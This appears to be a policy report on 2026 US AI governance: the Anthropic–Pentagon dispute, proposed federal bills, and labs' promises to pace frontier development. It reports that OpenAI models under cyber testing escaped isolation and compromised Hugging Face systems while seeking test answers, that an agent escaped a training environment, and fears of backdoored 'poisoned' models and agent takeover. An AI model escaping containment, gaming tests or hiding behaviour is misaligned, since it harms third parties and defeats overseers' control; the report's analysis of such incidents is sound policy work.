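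For example, suppose that five labs each submit six models a year and that each evaluation takes 30 days. A team that can test two models at once could finish about 24 of the 30 models a year. If the law set a deadline for review, labs could release the other six or so without a finished evaluation. If the law required approval instead, those six would have to wait, and the queue would grow every year. More staff would solve both problems, and the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier labs, direct government testing could be faster than building a market of private assessors.

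Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House has so far preferred voluntary measures, most recently a joint commitment that six companies signed in late September. Three proposals in Congress would go further. None was law on 4 December, when Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force.

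Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might know that the regulator could block its model but not exactly how to avoid that. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a form of licensing that Executive Order 14409 did not authorise.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, covers more than release. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A review before release might have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during an internal test. The act is also the only one of the three that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

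Trahan argues for legislation on the grounds that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than in the national security apparatus. The events of June support this. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no details of the security concern in its letter, and OpenAI's customers had no published standard for judging why they had to wait. Unlike voluntary review, a law would also bind every company it covers, so a lab could slow down without expecting its American rivals to use the time to overtake it.

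Opponents fear that approval would be slow and that American companies would lose their lead, a fear Trump shared when he refused to sign the May draft. Chinese developers of open-weight models would carry on regardless. A clear power to block models would also be risky, because officials hostile to a company could use it more easily than export rules that barely fit. Judges could check such abuse if Congress gave developers a right of appeal and required the government to explain its decisions in writing.

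Another difficulty is that most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. By then, the NCSC expects open models to have matched the cyber capability of today's frontier models.

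## Military and intelligence agencies as customers and overseers

The US government buys models that it also reviews, so it can have three roles with the same model. As a buyer, it negotiates terms and can switch suppliers. As a tester, it checks the model for dangers. As an authority, it can impose orders or penalties on the developer, whether or not it is a customer.

The roles of customer and overseer can conflict. A military buyer wants a model that carries out its requests, while a tester may conclude that the model should refuse some of them. An official with authority over a company can also punish it for rejecting terms he wanted as a buyer. Anthropic accused the Department of Defense, which now uses the name Department of War, of doing this in 2026.

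### How a model reaches the military

Papers from that dispute describe the route in unusual detail. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models went through these steps:

1. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects.
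2. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the government's purchasing agency authorised Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information.
3. Anthropic supplies each model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and its role in deployment ends there.
4. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.
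5. Once in use, the model stays fixed. Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and can only offer a newly trained replacement, which goes through the tests again.

National security users get Claude Gov, a version of Claude with fewer protections than the public one. It has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, rather than filters that can stop harmful activity. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts.

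Anthropic can still influence the model by training it before delivery and through a usage policy that the customer accepts by contract. It has no technical way to enforce that policy, and would probably learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

By January 2026 the policy allowed the military to use models for offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

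### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers wrote existing surveillance law without AI in mind.

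On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide it without the restrictions.

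Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide such access. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and had offered to help it move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He ordered the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

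Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. The two-year Pentagon agreement it had won in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million, or about $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's yearly value.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation, and that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban. Anthropic was offering to relax its rule, but Michael's objection was reasonable because such calls would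 have given the company a say in particular operations.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged them in different courts on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
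|---|---|---|
| Who might tamper with a system | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the measures | 8 April: leaves the exclusion in force |
| Judgment | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Main reason for the exclusion, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
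| Chance to respond | Unlawfully late | Fair |

The March injunction covered Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation, but the Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

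In August, the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that § 3252 targets covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" replacement. Lin found that the measures violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that nothing in the record showed the Pentagon had considered less intrusive steps.

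The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

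The courts split partly because § 4713, unlike the other law, does not require an adversary. That difference does not explain why they disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The documents strongly support Lin's finding. Michael's memo attributed the rising risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the date on the designation, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

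The Pentagon's later worry about a poisoned replacement is more reasonable than its first claim. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Tests could miss a behaviour that a developer hid, but this risk applies to every AI supplier, including those the Pentagon kept. The evidence of past refusals is also weaker than it sounds. In the example the government cited repeatedly, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

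Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that it probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

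For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling covers the wider measures, including the government-wide ban and the boycott by military suppliers.

### What the other labs agreed

OpenAI reached its own agreement on classified use on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two are much the same as Anthropic's.

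OpenAI's published contract wording is weaker than these red lines. It allows use "for all lawful purposes", which is very close to the phrase Anthropic had refused. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it, but the published wording gives a date only for a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

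On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The ban is closer to Anthropic's position but still covers only deliberate surveillance. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

OpenAI got more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and updates, and its security-cleared engineers help the government use them. The company expects this to let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true if the weapon has to work offline, but a connected weapon could send its data to the cloud, and OpenAI would then have to rely on its filters and staff.

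Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI is more likely to notice a breach under its arrangement, but Anthropic's bans make it clearer what counts as one.

Less is public about the other companies' terms. Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, carrying a Reuters report, describes a Google contract that allows "any lawful government purpose". Curry's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had accepted "any lawful use".

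According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May to put AI on its classified networks with those three companies and five others: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. In a July letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the department had released "no meaningful information" about guardrails in the contracts. Google or SpaceX may therefore have negotiated exceptions that the public does not know about.

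OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every lab the same terms as OpenAI. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. But none of OpenAI, Google or SpaceX is known to have made a contract conditional on the Pentagon lifting the designation.

There is no sign that the labs had agreed on a common limit, so none of the others broke a promise to Anthropic. The similar wording of their contracts isn't evidence of coordination either, because Hegseth's January order required it of every supplier. Still, the episode is poor evidence that a limit can survive when several labs believe in it separately. Anthropic's refusal had more effect on whose model the Pentagon used than on what the Pentagon could do with a model. The refusal may have helped OpenAI win its clause on surveillance,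 which came three days after the break, although OpenAI does not credit Anthropic.

### Intelligence agencies and restricted cyber models

Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Claude Mythos Preview before giving anyone outside the company access, and later extended access to government partners. According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the NSA began deploying the model around mid-April, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

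The NSA is part of the department that was excluding Anthropic. Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. But some officials may have feared it and still thought the model too useful to give up.

How the NSA uses Mythos is not public. The agency gathers foreign intelligence and protects national security systems, so it could use the model to break into foreign networks or secure American ones. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, but the terms for Mythos may differ. OpenAI wrote in March that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. It is unclear whether they have since signed one.

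Giving defenders a head start is more complicated when the defender is an intelligence agency, because the agency may want to keep a zero-day it finds secret and use it for spying. American users then remain exposed if someone else finds the flaw. If the agency tells the software's maker, the patch protects everyone, including the agency's targets. A software company searching its own code has no such reason to delay a patch.

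The NSA's director decides which models qualify for government review, and the agency can then use the reviewed models in its own work.

In October, Trump gave Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a larger role in AI policy. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead a new task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) describes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, as its co-leader. Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. By 19 October, Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) had profiled Clayton as a leading figure in AI policy.

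That list of groups suggests a broader purpose than espionage. A task force can coordinate agencies and consult companies, but it could block a model only if existing law gave it the authority. Clayton also oversees agencies that use frontier models, so he has an interest in both the models' safety and the agencies' access to them.

### Should the security agencies supervise?

OpenAI argues for federal testing on the grounds that the government has classified intelligence and secure computers. This argument applies most strongly to the security agencies. They also have long experience keeping secrets from foreign spies, which matters if an enemy could gain a model's abilities by stealing it.

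Supporters of the Pentagon also make a democratic argument, that voters elect the president but not the heads of AI companies. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses of it.

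This is a good reason for the government to have the final word on military operations, as Amodei conceded, but a weaker reason to punish a supplier that declines. The Pentagon could have bought a model without Anthropic's restrictions from another company, and within hours it had an agreement with OpenAI.

Democratic authority also depends on voters and legislators knowing what the government does. Under "any lawful use", the executive branch first decides what is lawful, often in secret. Under Claude Gov's terms, even the developer cannot see how the military uses its model. The public learned most details of those terms only because Anthropic sued.

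The evidence that security agencies favour offence is weaker. The NSA reportedly had Mythos in April while CISA still lacked it, and the White House objected to giving more organisations access partly out of concern about computing power for the government. Both suggest that national security users had priority over some civilian defenders. But the NSA also does defensive work, and there is no public record of how it divided its use of the model between offence and defence.

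The government could reduce some of the risk by separating the three roles. A civilian body that does not run military or intelligence operations, such as CAISI, could judge whether a model is safe to release, with classified advice from the NSA. Congressional committees could examine actual uses in closed session. The Pentagon could publish the usage limits in its contracts, as OpenAI did with part of its own contract, because a rule against mass surveillance reveals nothing about a particular operation.

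## Promises to slow development, and what followed

Access programmes and government reviews mostly determine who may use a finished model. Between June and November 2026, the labs also made statements about how fast they would build the next one. Most of these statements either depended on a condition that nobody had met or asked somebody else to act. Few were ordinary promises, so their exact wording matters.

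### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, describes how much of the work of building Claude had passed to Claude, although people still chose which problems to work on. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic thought this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In one recurring test, a model has to make the training code of a small AI system run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026.

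Anthropic concluded that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It wrote that if developers had systems for verifying each other's restraint, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also wrote that a meaningful pause would need labs in several countries to take part, so restraint by American companies alone might not be enough.

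"Expect" is weaker than "will", and the offer has no date, length or trigger. Anthropic acknowledged part of this, writing that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It promised to research verification and talk with other companies.

In repeated-game terms, Anthropic offered to cooperate once defectors can be detected quickly enough. The offer requires nothing of Anthropic until then. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". He based this on Dario Amodei's earlier essays, which suggested to him that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The offer fits that reading, but it would fit equally well if Anthropic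 wanted a joint pause and saw no point in pausing alone. Anthropic argued that a lab pausing alone would mainly change which lab was in front.

OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, writing in a report that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### The July incident and the staff petition

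In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced some safeguards for the tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to Nolan, they were trying to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests.

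The incident changed the argument about pacing because the damage came from models that were being tested. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no restriction on customers would have helped. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reports, and later said OpenAI might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

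"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The petition focuses on automated AI research, which Anthropic had raised in June, so the incident probably added urgency to an existing concern. Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of safety at Google DeepMind all signed it.

The signatories wanted different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments they left on the petition's website. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for pacing should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, preferred that the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily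 before the government steps in. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. The more than 1,200 signatures are therefore good evidence that the staff share a worry, but they do little to show that the staff would support any particular slowdown.

### OpenAI's pause in August

The only promise that led directly to slower training predated all of these. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. The pause depended on OpenAI's own test results and applied regardless of what rivals did.

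When OpenAI could not rule out that level in Astra, it announced on 7 August that it would slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards. It also voluntarily told the White House that the release would be late. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI still meant to release Astra eventually.

OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run "remains on hold" while it ran smaller ones and gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models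 pursue the goals their developers intend.

OpenAI also added monitoring that looks for signs of malicious activity inside its models and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, reports that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If that had to come from a fixed supply, OpenAI could do about a sixth less of this work. The monitoring could therefore slow the company for longer than the two-week pause did.

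OpenAI has been inconsistent about the cause. In late July, more than a week before the Astra result, Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training. In August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". If Altman and the August post meant the same pause, it began before the Astra result, and OpenAI deserves credit for acting earlier than its framework required.

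OpenAI paused only one stage of training, and it released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it would slow down. OpenAI judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It is unclear when, or whether, the largest run resumed.

Anthropic did not match the pause. It argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This did not break the June offer, because only one rival had slowed, for only two weeks, and nobody outside could verify it. But tacitly coordinating labs would be expected to slow down when a rival does, and the first lab to slow its training got no visible response.

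### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The idea was already circulating at OpenAI. Three days earlier, Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, reported Jakub Pachocki's warning that labs might need to slow down as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor.

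Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a group of agents had attacked targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could take over the whole internet. He treated this as a problem for every lab because less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

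The plan has three steps, and each depends on different people:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
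3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Only step one was a promise by Anthropic, and a company can keep it without slowing at all. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress would still seem fast, which makes it hard to tell whether a lab has heeded the call. If a lab planned to double its speed but increased it by only half, it would have slowed relative to its plans, but outsiders who did not know those plans would see only that it had sped up.

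The plan may also not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for before models reach critical levels of capability. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. If that lead resembles the four to six months by which open-weight models trail the frontier, step two could add half a year at most. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China, the hardest part of the plan. By November, Amodei could point to a planned US–Chinese hotline for reporting incidents, which falls far short of limits on training.

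Amodei published his essay at 10 am Eastern time. In Berkowitz's timeline, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, although he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 pm Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 pm Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed the right way but that "the details need working through".

None of the three said how much his company would slow down, when, or which model it would delay. Their posts may have made each lab more confident about the others' intentions, which matters in a stag hunt, but they contained no specific commitment that a rival could accuse them of breaking. Altman had also told Fortune the day before that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Staying private may cost OpenAI money, but it would not require the company to train models more slowly.

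Constantin reports that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. As in August, something had gone wrong inside the company. Pausing after an internal accident is a safety procedure, and OpenAI might have done it even if Amodei had never written his essay.

### Two proposals on 30 November

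Amodei and OpenAI each published a further proposal on 30 November. The shared date is more likely due to circumstances than to an arrangement between them. OpenAI had promised in October to publish proposals on pacing "soon", and Democrats who favoured regulation were about to take control of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) places Amodei's essay in that context.

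Amodei wanted a law with five elements. It would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from taking over all the work of building their successors, and pace the frontier as a whole. He said Anthropic had voluntarily taken several first steps towards these principles and hoped to formalise them over time. In the clearest of these steps, outside evaluators had begun working inside the company, as he had promised in September.

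In June, Anthropic wanted the option of a temporary pause. In November its chief executive, Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He still wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The June offer may technically stand, but Amodei no longer seems to expect anyone to accept it.

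OpenAI addressed other labs as well as governments. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

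Pachocki had described the mechanism a week earlier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises it as a plan in which each lab would individually adopt common limits, based partly on perplexity, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. This is more precise than anything in the September posts because it ties what a lab must do to a measurement. But Altman and Brockman did not say who would check the limits, what would happen to a lab that ignored them, or where the first limit should be, and until a lab sets a number, its promise cannot delay a model.

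Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's data and offering to work on shared measures. He had reservations about the yardstick and did not accept a specific limit.

### Promises compared with conduct

| Promise or proposal | Condition | Who could check it | Observed behaviour by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 June: expects to slow or pause | Verification systems exist and other frontier developers verifiably slow | Nobody yet | No pause known; did not match OpenAI's in August |
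| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July: asks for tools to pace | None; staff asked the government to act | Companies promised nothing to check | No employer bound |
| OpenAI, August: slows Astra until safeguards are ready | OpenAI's own tests cannot rule out Critical capability | OpenAI; officials reviewed Astra before release | Two-week pause in some training; Astra released 3 September |
| Anthropic, 12 September: admits embedded evaluators | None | The evaluators | Evaluators at work by November |
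| Musk, Altman and Hassabis, 12 September: endorse pacing | None stated | Nobody, without a stated speed or date | OpenAI paused some work in September; no slowdown known at SpaceXAI or Google |
| Amodei, 30 November: voluntary first steps towards five legal principles | None for Anthropic's own steps | Evaluators, in part | Evaluators at work; too early to judge any effect on pace |
| OpenAI, 30 November: shared capability limits | Labs adopt limits and show safeguards before passing them | No body named | No first limit set |

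No lab in the table clearly broke a promise. The promises that companies kept were the ones they could carry out alone, and the conditions for a joint slowdown never arose. OpenAI's own account of its pauses is the only direct evidence that any company slowed training.

The new models released in the autumn are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic followed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with 5.2 versions, and OpenAI followed Astra with GPT‑6.2 Astra in November. From April to November, OpenAI released a leading model about every two to three months, with no visible gap after its August pause.

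This rules out a halt, which nobody had promised, but not a slowdown, because a launch date mostly reflects decisions made months before. Outside estimates suggest that the largest pretraining runs take three to four months, so the base model behind a November release had probably begun training by the summer. The effect of a decision made in September might not appear until 2027.

### Pretraining loss since early 2026

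Measurements of the models themselves should be more informative. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT‑3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, analysed the figures.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) compared the loss of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the results, one for the period before February 2026 and one for the period after. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year in the first period and about 0.156 a year in the second, or 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit, so that model does not account for the faster fall.

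This seems inconsistent with an industry slowdown, but the break came four months before Anthropic's offer and seven before Amodei's essay. A single trend line from February to November also averages over the months before and after the promises, so it would hide a modest change in September. These data also cannot test OpenAI's August pause, because it affected reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and is not included in this measure.

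The cause of the acceleration is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman had described a model that appeared around March, near the start of the acceleration, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI was catching up after a delay, and the pace should drop again once it has used its backlog of ideas and computing power. The commenter treats this as the default explanation, without claiming to know that it is true. It fits the timing well. If it is right, the next few models could show slower progress even if OpenAI makes no effort to slow down.

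Lower loss may also matter less in practice than the sevenfold figure suggests. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that loss does not measure this difference.

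A separate METR assessment, dated 5 November, provides evidence on Anthropic. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that if the assessment is right, AI was already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected. nostalgebraist is more sceptical in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. On one index of capability, progress roughly doubled in speed once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic's progress could have sped up because it belatedly adopted the training methods that had sped up OpenAI's, without any self-reinforcing process.

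These disagreements matter more for how urgent pacing is than for whether it has begun, since none of these writers identifies a slowdown at either company. The available data are consistent with either no slowdown or a slight one from a very high speed.

### Sacks's challenge and the charge of self-interest

Late on 12 September, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that their calls for pacing were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season manipulation. Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage, for example by burdening competitors.

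It is unclear whether either lab replied to Sacks directly, but both have given reasons that amount to an answer. Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators that morning without waiting for a law, but argued that limiting the rate of progress required coordination. OpenAI wrote in November that shared rules were needed to keep cautious labs from falling behind, and cited its September pause as a sacrifice it had already made. OpenAI therefore met part of the challenge by slowing some work without being ordered to. Anthropic voluntarily opened itself to inspection, which is useful, but it is not known to have slowed its work.

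Sacks's test cannot show whether a lab is sincere. Even a sincere lab may refuse to slow down alone if it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and a lab hoping for favourable rules could pause for two weeks to improve its case.

The labs' commercial position gives better grounds for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive proposed the rules for slowing development. He accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. In his case for pacing, Amodei himself argues that labs could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Limits that hold every company at its current distance from the others would benefit the leader most. Berkowitz adds a political motive, which is that backing moderate rules may help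 the industry avoid harsher ones, such as the forced pause that Senator Bernie Sanders has sought.

Regulatory capture usually works through a fixed cost that large companies barely notice. A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 10% from one that earns $200 million. Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies, which reduces this danger as long as the law's threshold stays high. Musk's support is also evidence against a simple plot by the leading companies, although a company that is behind could hope to catch up while the others slow down.

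By late November Amodei was asking Congress to bind his own company, and he warned against trusting big technology firms to regulate themselves. Terry (2026) was unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, she described the principles as Amodei's own regulations and their reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Her complaint is partly fair, because a company that drafts the law can protect itself in the details. The labs could address it by supporting rules that outsiders write, including limits that let followers catch up. They could also give evaluators their planned training schedules in advance, so that someone outside the company could tell a slowdown from an ordinary delay.

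## Common standards and the White House Accord

When labs promised to slow down in 2026, no common body could define "slow" or check whether they had done so. The labs had been cooperating on narrower matters for three years. In September, three of them began planning a standards body, and six companies signed an accord at the White House.

### What rivals already share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, shortly after they and three other companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists the forum's aims, including advancing safety research, working out best practices and sharing information with lawmakers, industry, academics and civil society. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

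The members' information-sharing agreement also lets them warn one another of dangers. If Google finds a prompt that gets past Gemini's safeguards, for example, it can tell OpenAI before attackers try the same prompt on GPT. Such warnings reveal little that would help a rival sell more, and they don't require any company to delay a model.

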